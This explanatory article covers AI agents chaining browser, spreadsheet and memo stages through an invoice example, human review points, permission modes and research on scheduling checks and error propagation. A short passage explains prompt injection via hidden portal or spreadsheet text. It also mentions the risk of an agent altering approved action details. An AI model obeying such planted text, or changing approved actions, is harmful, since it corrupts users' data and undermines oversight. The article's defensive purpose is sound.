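# Chaining AI tools across applications, with human review between stages

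## How a chain from browser to spreadsheet works, and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's commands. The model writes a command, such as one to open a page or enter a number in a cell. The software runs it and returns the result to the model as text or a screenshot. This repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. The model's context is all the input it has at a given moment, including the user's request, the pages it has opened, and the results of its earlier commands.

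Office work usually spans several applications. People look things up on websites, enter them in a spreadsheet and then write a document about the result. Several companies now sell agents that do this whole chain of work. A stage is the part of the chain that takes place in one application, and a handoff is the transfer of data or instructions from one stage to the next. A review point is a place where the chain stops until a person has checked the work and decided how to proceed.

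### The invoice example

Suppose a company has eight suppliers, each of which posts its invoices on its own website (a vendor portal). At the end of November, an employee asks an agent to collect the month's invoices, enter them in the budget spreadsheet, compare them with October's and draft a memo for the finance director. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes almost the same job, in which the company's AI model, Claude, opens the tabs, reads each invoice and builds the spreadsheet. The user then imports last month's budget and asks what has changed. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists invoice reconciliation among its suggested tasks. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) mentions finance teams that turn several workbooks into a variance memo, which explains where the figures differed from the forecast.

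In the browser stage, the model receives the request, the list of portals and, once a page has loaded, the page itself as text, an image or both. It outputs mostly navigation steps, such as opening the billing tab, clicking the newest invoice or going back. Logins need separate handling. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, uses the accounts the user has already signed in to, while OpenAI's cloud browser pauses at the login page and shows the user a secure form whose contents the model never receives. When an invoice is on screen, the model picks out the vendor, invoice number, date and amount. The page also contains other details, such as payment terms, a subtotal before tax, or a note that a credit will follow. The browser stage passes the four values to the spreadsheet stage and may leave out the rest.

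The spreadsheet stage starts from those values and a description of the workbook's sheets, column headings and filled rows. The model issues a command to enter, for example, Northgate Hosting, NH-2071, November 3 and 1,480.00 in row 14, and the spreadsheet recalculates the column total. Still in the spreadsheet, the model then receives October's budget, matches the vendors and calculates the differences by writing formulas or running a short program. Northgate charged 1,320.00 in October, so hosting is up by about 12 percent. Matching vendors takes some judgment, since "Northgate Hosting" in one month and "Northgate Ltd" in the other may or may not be the same supplier.

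To write the memo, the model receives the rows, the differences and perhaps some instructions about length. It produces sentences such as "Hosting costs rose 12 percent." By the time the finance director reads that figure, it has gone through two handoffs since the invoice.

Some failures are obvious, such as a portal timing out or a formula returning an error code, and someone deals with them. A silent error is a wrong value or a lost passage that looks plausible and raises no error message. For example, if the model reads 1,480.00 as 1,840.00, the spreadsheet still totals the column without an error, and a false 39 percent rise in hosting costs ends up in the memo. No later step will catch the mistake unless it checks the figure against the invoice.

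Prompt injection is text planted in a page, file or cell that an AI model treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page in its context, with no reliable way to separate instructions from material it should only read. As a harmless example, Northgate could put white text on a white background asking any AI reader to write its name in capitals. NORTHGATE HOSTING might then appear in the budget, although the employee never asked for capitals and could not see the request. Spreadsheets can carry such text as easily as web pages can. Anthropic names vendor files and downloaded templates as possible carriers in its guidance for Claude for Excel, and reports tests in which such text could lead the add-in to change critical data or extract sensitive information.

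### Ways to join the stages

For the user, the simplest arrangement is one agent session that moves between applications and keeps its context. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, works like this: the session belongs to the user's account, so a task that starts in the browser can continue in the desktop app. Anthropic also links its add-ins for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook, so that Claude can draft a Word memo from an open workbook without the user copying anything across. (These add-ins can read and change only files that are already open; Claude cannot open or switch files itself.)

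If the invoice page stays in the context, the model can look back at it while writing the memo and find that the amount excluded tax. But text planted in a portal also stays in the context, and it can affect a paragraph that the model writes an hour later. Context is also limited. The Excel add-in automatically compacts long conversations into new ones, so by the twentieth invoice the model may have only a condensed version of the first.

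Separate tools can instead do one stage each and leave a file for the next. A browsing agent saves a table of invoices, a spreadsheet tool imports it, and a writing tool opens the finished workbook, each with no memory of the earlier work. One product can contain both arrangements. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, has a persistent file system shared between sessions, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*. One session could therefore leave the invoice table there for another to pick up.

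A file passed between stages limits what data can get through. A program can check that the date column contains dates and the amount column contains numbers, and a person can open the file and read it. But information that has no column is lost. Without a currency column, for example, an amount in euros may be treated as dollars. The file also needs a place to record provenance, or where each piece of data came from, such as a column with the address of each invoice page.

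A developer can also fix the order of the steps in advance. The workflow is then a graph in which each node is a step and the arrows determine what follows. For the invoices, ordinary code might download each one and pass it to a model, which extracts the four fields. Code then checks that the amount is a number and the invoice number is new, adds the row and, after the last portal, subtracts October's figures from November's. A model drafts the memo, and the run stops for human review. Because the model handles only two steps and doesn't determine which step comes next, the run is easier to predict and stops where the developer specified. However, the workflow adapts less well to change. When a vendor redesigns its portal, the download step fails, whereas an agent would probably find the new button.

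Recorded procedures fall between a free agent and a fixed graph. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026), Microsoft plans to preview a Skills Recorder by the end of 2026. The recorder captures a user's steps in the browser and turns them into a skill that Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, can repeat.

Products mix these structures in ways the user may not notice. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains that Claude can break a complex task into parts and coordinate several sub-agents in parallel. If each portal went to its own sub-agent, the main session might receive eight short reports instead of the pages themselves. What looks to the employee like a single conversation would then contain a handoff.

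### How a workflow stops and resumes

A language model does nothing between outputs, so the software around it has to handle the waiting. When a run reaches a review point, that software saves the state of the task: the conversation so far, the completed steps, the location of any files and the exact action awaiting a decision. It sends the person a request and can then shut down. When the person answers, whether a minute or a weekend later, the software reloads the state, adds the answer and continues the run.

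Aerocall, a small vendor of agent software, documents this exchange. Its approval request shows the tool the agent is requesting, the exact parameters, what the agent was doing at the time and a risk level. If the person approves, the tool runs with those parameters. If the person rejects the request, the agent receives the refusal and can adjust its approach or ask what to do. The person can also edit the parameters before approving. In the invoice example, the person would change 1,840.00 to 1,480.00 and let the write go ahead.

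The prompts in the big consumer products are mostly about permission. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options such as denying the action, allowing it once, or allowing all low-risk actions from then on. Claude's newer side panel in Chrome lets the user allow everything on the website, allow one action, or deny it. An employee who spots a wrong amount in such a prompt would have to deny the action and explain the correction in the chat.

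The saved state doesn't change while the workflow is paused, but the portal and the spreadsheet can. Overnight, the portal may end the login session, or a colleague may put something else in row 14, so the workflow should reread the target cells before writing to them. If the software resumes by repeating the whole step, and that step wrote to the budget before the pause, Northgate's invoice will be entered twice.

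Approval requests are awkward in scheduled runs because the user may not be there to answer them. In Cowork, a scheduled task that needs a tool set to "Always ask" may wait for the user or finish without the tool. A monthly memo due to be emailed on Monday could then be written but not sent.

### Four places to look

Review points differ in when the workflow stops and what the reviewer sees. For a rough time estimate, we can assume that each of the eight portals has three invoices, for a total of 24 rows.

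In plan approval, the person accepts or changes the agent's plan before work starts. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that in the classic version of Claude's side panel, the plan names the websites Claude will use and the approach it will follow. The employee could read such a plan in a minute and see that it lists only seven of the eight portals, or that the agent will use invoice dates when the company budgets by payment date. The employee could not catch a misread amount at this stage, because the agent has not opened an invoice yet. In the newer Cowork version of the panel, Claude begins without plan approval, though it may ask a question or two first.

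Some evidence suggests that people engage with plans more than with other requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes the low figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The comparison is hard to interpret because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and a user may reject a plan out of preference rather than because they caught a mistake. The data also come from programmers, who may treat a plan for a budget differently.

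An action approval is a prompt asking the person to allow a single action, such as editing a cell range or submitting a form. If the agent asked before every action, with four browser actions per invoice and one write per row, the employee would face 120 prompts. At five seconds each, these would take ten minutes, spread over the whole run, and attention tends to decline as prompts accumulate, which is known as approval fatigue. Coherent's *Agent modes and approvals*, the manual for a spreadsheet agent, advises that a clear prompt should make the action and the affected area of the workbook understandable. Even a prompt that meets this standard may show only row 14 and the number 1,840.00, without the invoice the employee needs to check it.

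The employee can judge from such a prompt whether the action is the wrong sort to take, such as overwriting October's figures or emailing the memo to a vendor. Products have been narrowing their prompts toward cases like these. An older Anthropic help page, *Claude in Excel*, describes a confirmation pop-up each time Claude triggers a tool, whereas Anthropic's current guidance for the add-in describes a warning before Claude overwrites existing data and a confirmation before risky operations.

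In a handoff review, a person checks the output of one stage before the next stage uses it. In the example, the review fits best after the agent has filled in the November rows and before it compares them or writes about them. This is slightly earlier than the handoff to the memo, but it avoids doing the comparison twice. The employee sees 24 rows and can check each against its invoice if the row links to it. At twenty seconds a row, this takes eight minutes, slightly less than the 120 prompts would take, and the employee sees 1,840.00 next to the invoice that contradicts it. Without the links, the employee can do little more than scan for odd numbers. Current spreadsheet tools help with part of this. Claude for Excel can cite the cells behind an answer, and in IT-Online's *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (2026), a Microsoft executive describes edits in Excel that show what changed and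 why. If these records lead only to a cell, the reviewer still has to find the vendor's page.

Users can add this stop themselves in the request. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Can Now Fill Out Forms And Send Messages In Chrome* (2026) cites an OpenAI example in which the user tells ChatGPT to fill in a registration form and "stop before submitting." The employee could likewise ask the agent to fill in the sheet, put a link beside each amount and wait. People who build agents for a team can set the stop in advance. OpenAI lets them require permission before steps such as editing a spreadsheet or sending an email, and its *Workspace agents security overview* lists human approval as the default for actions that write data. Strictly, these are action approvals, but one that comes just before the first edit can serve as a handoff review, provided the person can see the invoices the agent has collected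 and not just the name of the action.

In a final review, a person checks only the finished result. Reading a one-page memo takes perhaps two minutes, long enough to notice a missing supplier or an absurd total, but the reader needs to know something about hosting to judge whether a 39 percent rise in its cost is plausible. To verify the figure, the reader has to trace it from the memo to the spreadsheet cell to the invoice, so a thorough final review takes longer than the handoff review would have. It also comes too late for anything the agent has already sent. Vendors still treat final review as a minimum. Anthropic recommends against using Claude for Excel for final client deliverables without human review, and OpenAI tells users of its cloud browser to check the result and its sources before relying on it.

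### When current products ask

During 2026, automated checks took over many of the decisions that users had previously made through action approvals. An automated check is a rule or a separate model that allows, blocks or escalates an action or a handoff without asking a person. Claude Cowork has three settings. In Manual mode, Claude asks before using any tool that lacks standing permission. In Auto mode, an automated check reviews actions and blocks the ones it finds risky. Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user. In Skip mode, almost nothing stops the agent. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that Auto would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers still start in Manual, except in the Chrome side panel.

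OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work in July 2026 and has since retired its predecessor, ChatGPT agent, according to Quick Online Tips' *How to Use ChatGPT Agent (Now ChatGPT Work)* (2026). The desktop app can operate a spreadsheet program directly, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, and the user chooses among three permission modes. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its page on permissions, recommends starting with the mode that asks the user before the agent uses the internet or leaves its workspace. A second mode sends those requests to an automated reviewer, and the third, full access, removes the approvals.

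Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (September 2026) says that the user approves each action before it happens. But Mynavi News reports that the version that began working across websites in the Edge browser in November asks for confirmation only before sensitive operations.

| Product | How work crosses applications | When the agent asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Cowork | One session across browser, desktop, web and phone; linked Office add-ins share context | In Auto: when the check blocks an action and Claude finds no safer route; before permanently deleting files |
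| OpenAI: ChatGPT Work | Connected apps and a cloud browser; on the desktop, also local files and programs | By default before opening a new website in the cloud browser; for sign-in; before payments and other commitments |
| Microsoft: Copilot Cowork | Across Microsoft 365, and across websites in Edge | Before each action in Microsoft 365; in Edge, for logins, payments and sensitive operations |

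In December 2025, Google described a similar arrangement for its Chrome agent, in which the user confirms purchases before the agent makes them and a separate model reviews the agent's proposed actions.

Companies' descriptions of these stops do not always agree. Anthropic's permissions guide lists purchases among the things Claude may never do, while its announcement of the new side panel says Claude asks first. Anyone relying on a particular confirmation prompt would do well to test it before the real run.

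With Auto as the default, the invoice task can run in Cowork from the first portal to the finished memo without a person looking at anything in between. It may pause at the start, because Claude asks permission before accessing financial sites, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, and some vendor portals might count as financial sites. The automated check compares consequential actions with the user's original request, so it could well stop an attempt to send the budget to a stranger. But entering 1,840.00 in the amount column appears to be exactly what the employee asked for. Switching to Manual would add prompts about actions, but most of them would not show the invoice either. An employee who wants to compare amounts with invoices therefore has to ask the agent to stop and show both.

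## Calculating where to place checks

Each review takes some of the reviewer's time, but the longer the agent works without one, the more work it may build on a mistake. Researchers have tried to calculate the best balance from the agent's accuracy and the time needed to check and redo work. The calculation starts with how quickly small error rates add up.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that errors are independent, meaning a mistake in one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in another, and that nothing later corrects a mistake. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would complete only about 35 percent of its ten-step tasks correctly, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. In the invoice example, an agent that copies each of the 24 rows with 99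 percent accuracy has a 79 percent chance of getting them all right.

The same formula shows how long a task the agent can manage. The chance of success falls below one half at the 7th step if p is 0.9, at the 69th if it is 0.99 and at the 693rd if it is 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues from this that gains in step accuracy which look small on a short test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

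Both assumptions often fail. If later steps sometimes repair earlier mistakes, and errors are otherwise independent, the real failure rate is below 1 − pⁿ. Dependence between errors can raise or lower the failure rate, as Wang, Wen and colleagues note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). An agent that misunderstands one vendor's layout may get all three of that vendor's invoices wrong and the other 21 right. If mistakes cluster like this, the same number of wrong rows falls into fewer runs, and more runs are free of errors. But an early mistake can also make later steps harder, and then accuracy measured on single steps overstates the chain's reliability. However the errors depend on each other, the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. For 24 rows with a 1 percent risk each, that limit is 24 percent, compared with a 21 percent chance if the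 errors are independent.

Chains can succeed far more often than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that require calls to web services, both as single subtasks and as chains of up to 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the single subtasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35 percent for a chain of 20, but the actual rate was 72.7 percent. Across all the models, excluding two test environments in which no model completed the full chain, the predicted rate was 41.4 percent and the actual rate was 74.4 percent.

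Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a model that handles the early part of an environment tends to handle the rest, so failures cluster. Second, the grading covers only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on, so some mistakes don't affect the score. This grading makes the benchmark a poor test of the formula, but some mistakes in real office work are harmless too. A wrong invoice number in row 14, unlike a wrong amount, doesn't change the total in the memo.

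Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how much recovery matters. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of failing. Without any recovery, about 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25 percent chance of recovering at each step, about 60 percent survive. The numbers are made up for illustration, but people add checks to a long chain for the same reason. A good check raises the recovery rate, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

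### A model of when to stop

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate where to place checks done by a person. They began by watching eight people supervise three commercial agents on five tasks. In one task, similar to the invoice example, the agents had to turn scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and email it to a reimbursement office. They entered some values that did not match the invoices. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end.

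Most participants handled errors through what the paper calls the confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo cycle. The person first confirms whether the current result looks right. If it doesn't, they diagnose the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning until they find the first wrong one. They then correct the agent by explaining the mistake, and the agent redoes that step and everything after it. For example, if the employee finds a false hosting figure in the memo, they look back through the agent's history, find the misread invoice and tell the agent the right amount. The agent then fixes the row, recalculates the difference and rewrites the paragraph.

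The model calculates the expected time for this cycle. It assumes that each step has a known chance of success, that one error makes every later state wrong too, and that the person always recognizes a wrong state. It also treats everything before an approved state as correct. For simplicity, let confirming a state take time c, inspecting one step during diagnosis take d, and redoing one step take r. The paper allows these times and the chance of success to vary by step.

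Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to a correct finished task is:

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × d + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

V(j) is the shortest expected time from a verified step j to the end, and the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The three parts follow the cycle:

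- The person always spends c on the check itself.
- If all the steps since the last check are right, which has probability p to the power j − i, only the time from j onward remains.
- If m is the first wrong step, the person inspects every step from i + 1 to m, the agent redoes every step from m to j, and the task continues from step m − 1, the last one known to be right. With equal accuracies, this has probability (1 − p) times p to the power m − i − 1.

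The full formula also includes the time to explain the correction. That term doesn't affect the choice of schedule, because each error needs a correction wherever the checks are.

Zhou and colleagues find the best schedule with dynamic programming, which solves the last part of a problem first and reuses the answer for earlier parts. The task always ends with a check, so from the second-to-last step there is only one option, and the formula gives its expected time. One step earlier there are two options, and the program calculates both and keeps the one with the shorter expected time. It continues this way back to the start. A ten-step task takes 55 calculations, although there are 512 possible schedules. The result lists the best next check for every starting point, so nothing needs recalculating if an error sends the task back to an earlier step. If the agent changes its plan, the program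 recalculates the remaining steps.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, traces research on where to inspect a production line back to 1964, and proves that evenly spaced inspections are best when all stages obscure the evidence of earlier faults at the same rate. Where stages obscure it faster, inspections should be closer together. Emadi's aim is to learn from many finished products which stage causes the defects, but the time model gives similar advice about uneven chains. In one simulation by Zhou and colleagues, four steps of a 16-step task had 75 percent accuracy and the rest had 90 or 95 percent, and the program placed checks closer together around the weak steps. In the invoice task, the weak steps might be the ones that use portals with blurry scans.

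### Two steps worked by hand

Suppose step one fills in the budget sheet and step two drafts the memo, each with p = 0.8. Confirming, inspecting, and redoing a step each take one minute.

We start at the end, with a verified sheet and only the memo to go. The final check takes one minute. There is a 20 percent chance that the memo is wrong, which costs one minute of inspection, one of redoing, and then the same expected time again, because the new memo could also be wrong:

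V(1) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), so V(1) = 1.75

Now suppose the employee checks only once, after both steps. There is a 64 percent chance that both are right and nothing remains to be done. There is a 20 percent chance that the sheet is wrong, in which case the employee inspects one step, the agent redoes two and the task starts over. And there is a 16 percent chance that the sheet is right but the memo is wrong, which means inspecting two steps, redoing one and continuing from the verified sheet:

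T(0, 2) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + T(0, 2)) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), so T(0, 2) = 2.95

If the employee also checks after step one, there is an 80 percent chance that the sheet passes and 1.75 minutes remain. Otherwise, the employee inspects one step, the agent redoes it and the task starts over:

T(0, 1) = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + T(0, 1)), so T(0, 1) = 3.5

The final check alone is faster. If redoing a step takes five minutes instead of one, V(1) rises to 2.75 and the order reverses:

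| Time to redo a step | Final check only | Check after step one and at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.95 minutes | 3.50 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5.95 minutes | 5.50 minutes |

The two schedules are equal when redoing a step takes 3.2 minutes. More generally, as long as confirming and inspecting each take one minute, the early check saves time if the redo time exceeds p² / (1 − p). The threshold rises steeply with accuracy:

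| Accuracy per step | Redo time above which the early check pays |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 minutes |
| 90% | 8.1 minutes |
| 95% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 98 minutes |

If the sheet is wrong, the agent has to redo it under either schedule, so the early check saves only the time needed to redo the work built on it, which here is the memo. An agent can redraft a one-page memo quickly, so by this calculation the employee might as well skip the handoff review and read the memo at the end.

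But the example assumes that every check takes the same time and catches every error. Comparing the 24 amounts with their invoices takes eight minutes whether it is done before or after the agent writes the memo, so doing it first adds no time and may avoid a redraft. The final check takes less time only if the reviewer reads quickly, and a quick reader would probably miss the 1,840.00 in row 14.

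### The experiment, and what better agents change

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people, mostly regular users of language models. The agents were simulated to keep their speed and accuracy the same for everyone. Participants supervised three types of task: filling an online shopping cart (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and playing the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps). They did each type twice, with similar content and an error in the same place, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with only a final check.

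Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.54 percent. The saving was 17 percent for shopping, 16 percent for Overcooked and 7 percent for image editing. It depended heavily on where the error was:

| Position of the error | Change in time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

This is consistent with the model, since an early error leaves more later work to redo. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred the final check. Each intermediate confirmation took 38 percent less time on average, because the person only had to consider the most recent steps. The model uses a fixed confirmation time, so it overestimates the time an extra check adds.

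The 13.54 percent probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. All the compared runs contained an error; each participant also did one error-free run, but only so that they wouldn't expect an error every time. At the accuracies the study assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and in those runs intermediate checks only add time. Some of the other runs would have more than one error, which favors the checks. The study also used short tasks with a clear right answer, and its sessions of about 15 minutes were too short to show how people would check after weeks of approving correct work.

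The exact position of the checks seems to matter less than their number. Zhou and colleagues simulated schedules that placed checks at random, with 5,000 runs for each frequency. Too few checks led to long redos and too many wasted the user's time, but at the best frequency, random schedules performed nearly as well as the calculated one in all three tasks. A team that knows roughly how often to check may not need the dynamic program.

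Agents have also improved since the study. It assumed they got 87.5 percent of steps right in shopping, 91 percent in image editing and 93 percent in Overcooked, based on runs with agents from 2025. The paper also varies the accuracy for a 16-step image-editing task in which confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10. At 70 percent accuracy or below, the program places a check after nearly every step. Above 80 percent, the number of checks falls quickly, and at 99 percent only the final check remains.

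The accuracy to put into the formula depends on what counts as a step. The models in *APIFlow-Bench* passed about 93 percent of single subtasks, but one subtask might involve renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading, which is more work than a click in an image editor. For a routine action by a good agent in late 2026, accuracy may well be closer to 99 percent than to 91. If so, the formula implies that many workflows that warranted intermediate checks in 2025 would need only a final one.

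Even if each step is 99 percent accurate, about 15 percent of 16-step runs contain an error, provided errors are independent and nothing repairs them. The model allows these errors because it assumes the final check will find every one.

### Reviewers who miss errors

That confidence is hard to justify. In the formative study by Zhou and colleagues, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. In three of those, they noticed something was off but overlooked the original mistake because the agent had kept going and they expected it to correct itself.

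The benefit of human review depends heavily on the catch rate, the share of errors the reviewer finds. Suppose the browser, spreadsheet and memo stages each independently introduce an error in 5 percent of runs. Without checks, 14.3 percent of runs (1 − 0.95³) end with an error. Suppose a person then reviews the output of every stage, including the memo before it goes out, and fixes the errors they catch. If they catch 80 percent of errors, each stage passes on an error in 1 percent of runs, and 3.0 percent of runs (1 − 0.99³) end with an error. If they catch only 15 percent, each stage passes on an error in 4.25 percent of runs, and 12.2 percent of runs end with an error.

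| Reviews | Catch rate | Runs that end with an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.3% |
| After each of the three stages | 80% | 3.0% |
| After each of the three stages | 15% | 12.2% |
| Final review only | 80% | 2.9% |
| Final review only | 15% | 12.1% |

Preventing one faulty run takes about 27 reviews with the attentive reviewer and about 147 with the inattentive one. In the second case, the company may still believe it has three safeguards.

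The last two rows assume that the final reviewer recognizes the given share of faulty runs and has every error in them repaired. At equal catch rates, one final review does as well as three reviews along the way. A handoff review is therefore justified only if it catches more errors than a final review would, saves a lot of rework, or comes before an irreversible action. If a handoff reviewer with the invoices at hand catches 80 percent of errors and a final reviewer who reads only the memo catches 15 percent, 3.0 percent of runs remain faulty with handoff reviews and 12.1 percent with a final review. Those catch rates are assumptions, and a company would have to measure its own.

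Adding a second reviewer may help less than it seems. Wang and colleagues point out that the chance of two checks both missing an error is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the errors the first missed. If each misses 20 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, 4 percent of errors get past both. But if the second reviewer overlooks half of what the first overlooked, 10 percent get past both. Two people who look at the same spreadsheet without the invoices are likely to miss the same wrong amounts. One of them would do better to work from the invoices or compare the total with the bank statement.

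A review that misses an error also makes it harder to find later, because in the model the person searches only the steps since the last approved state. If the employee approves the sheet with 1,840.00 in it and the finance director later questions the hosting figure, the employee following this procedure will look for a mistake in the memo. Recording what the reviewer compared, such as "amounts against invoices, rows 1 to 24," would at least show where to begin a second search.

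Another approach is to place checks where an error would damage the result most. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) planted faults in individual steps of more than 100 automatically generated workflows and measured how much worse the final answer got. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first, while later steps often repaired faults in the middle. These repairs contradict the time model's assumption that one error spoils everything after it. The system therefore gives priority to checking the last step, then the first, then steps that combine several inputs. In the invoice task, these would be the memo, the reading of the portals, and the comparison of October with November. The checks in *Sherlock* are done by language models, so its ranking doesn't account for whether a person could see the error at that point.

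The same system lets the workflow continue while a check is running and goes back to the last verified output if the check fails. This reduced running time by up to 48.7 percent compared with waiting for every check. A person's handoff review could work similarly. The agent drafts the memo while the employee checks the 24 rows, then discards the draft if a row is wrong. This is safe because a draft affects nobody until someone sends it.

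### Actions that cannot be undone

The time model counts only minutes, so a wrong amount in a draft counts the same as one in an email to the whole board if both take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding money, risk and emotional strain to the redo term.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a target, which avoids having to put a price on each error. An organization states what share of cases must come out right, and the method looks for the least expensive form of human oversight that achieves it, then tests that choice on new cases. The paper applies the method to audits of patient records, where an agent's stated confidence can determine which answers go to a clinician. Two models working alone had similar accuracy, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To reach a target of 76 percent, the first needed human review of 39.2 percent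 of cases and the second 29.6 percent, presumably because the second model's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The time model uses average accuracy, so it would not have shown this difference.

A target for the share of correct cases counts all failures equally. The method in *READY or Not* can therefore also limit the average loss in the worst cases. This would suit a company that can tolerate ten misspelled vendor names but not one payment to a stranger.

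The redo term makes no sense for actions that nobody can undo. The agent can correct a spreadsheet cell or rewrite a memo, but it can't unsend an email or reliably recover a payment. Redoing the work can also add to the damage. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which retrying an action after a lost confirmation duplicated its outside effects in 53 percent of trials. An agent that reruns everything from an earlier step could pay Northgate twice in the same way.

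Such an action needs a check immediately before it, even if the schedule has none there. Comparing the time a check takes with the time it is expected to save often leads to the same answer. Suppose a misdirected email takes ten hours to put right, the check takes one minute and the reviewer catches 80 percent of such mistakes. If the agent is right 99 percent of the time, the check saves an average of 4.8 minutes for each minute spent. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it saves only about half a minute, so the calculation would no longer justify it.

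There are still good reasons to keep the check. The 99.9 percent comes from ordinary runs, so it may not hold when someone has planted an instruction on a page to make the agent fail at exactly this action. The ten hours are also a guess, and some losses, such as a leaked budget, have no obvious upper limit. The check also takes little time, because irreversible actions are rare. The invoice task might need 120 prompts if the agent asked before every action, but it sends only one email. Zhou and colleagues propose studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy.

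The approval has to cover the exact action that follows. Wang and colleagues describe the risk that an agent changes the details between a person's approval and the action. If the employee approves a memo to the finance director, the software should send that text to that address, and ask for approval again if either changes. Often the simplest solution is to postpone the action. The agent can save the email as a draft for the employee to review and send.

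## Experiments on how errors pass from stage to stage

A later stage can pass an earlier mistake on unchanged, make it worse or, as often happened in the *Sherlock* tests, repair it. Some experiments give a model a long series of edits and measure the damage, while others plant an error and follow it through the later stages. These experiments study ordinary errors rather than attacks.

### Twenty edits to one file

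In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested what happens when a person gives a model one editing job after another without checking the results. They built a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, from real text files in 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming.

Grading edits like these would normally require an expert to prepare a correct version of every edited file. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with its inverse. For example, the model splits the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organization, into separate files by expense category. In a new session, it merges those files back into a single ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. Ten round trips in a row make 20 edits.

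The score is the similarity between the current file and the original, from 0 to 100. A program breaks both files into their parts and compares them, with different rules for each field. In a recipe, for example, ingredients and steps each count for 40 percent and tips for 20. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g does not lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it sharply. The method can miss a mistake that the inverse edit undoes, such as a wrong exchange rate that the model uses in both directions.

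The study covered 19 models, six of which appear here:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about 25 percent of the content on average, and all 19 models lost an average of 50 percent. Python files were the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving them almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields.

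Results after a few edits were a poor predictor of results after many. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. Extrapolating from the first round trip also gave poor predictions. If GPT 5.4 had lost the same share of the remaining content in every round trip as in the first, it would have ended at about 56, not 71.5. The damage slows but continues, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60 when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits.

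The averages also don't show that most round trips did little or no damage and a few did a lot. About 80 percent of the total loss came from round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such drop in 38 percent of its runs, and GPT 5.4 in 55 percent. Someone who checks the first few edits may therefore find nothing wrong and stop checking before a large drop occurs.

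Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors into it. This affects which simple checks are useful. If an agent reorganizes the November sheet, counting the rows before and after would reveal a missing invoice but not a changed amount. Comparing the column totals would catch most changed amounts, but not two amounts swapped between vendors.
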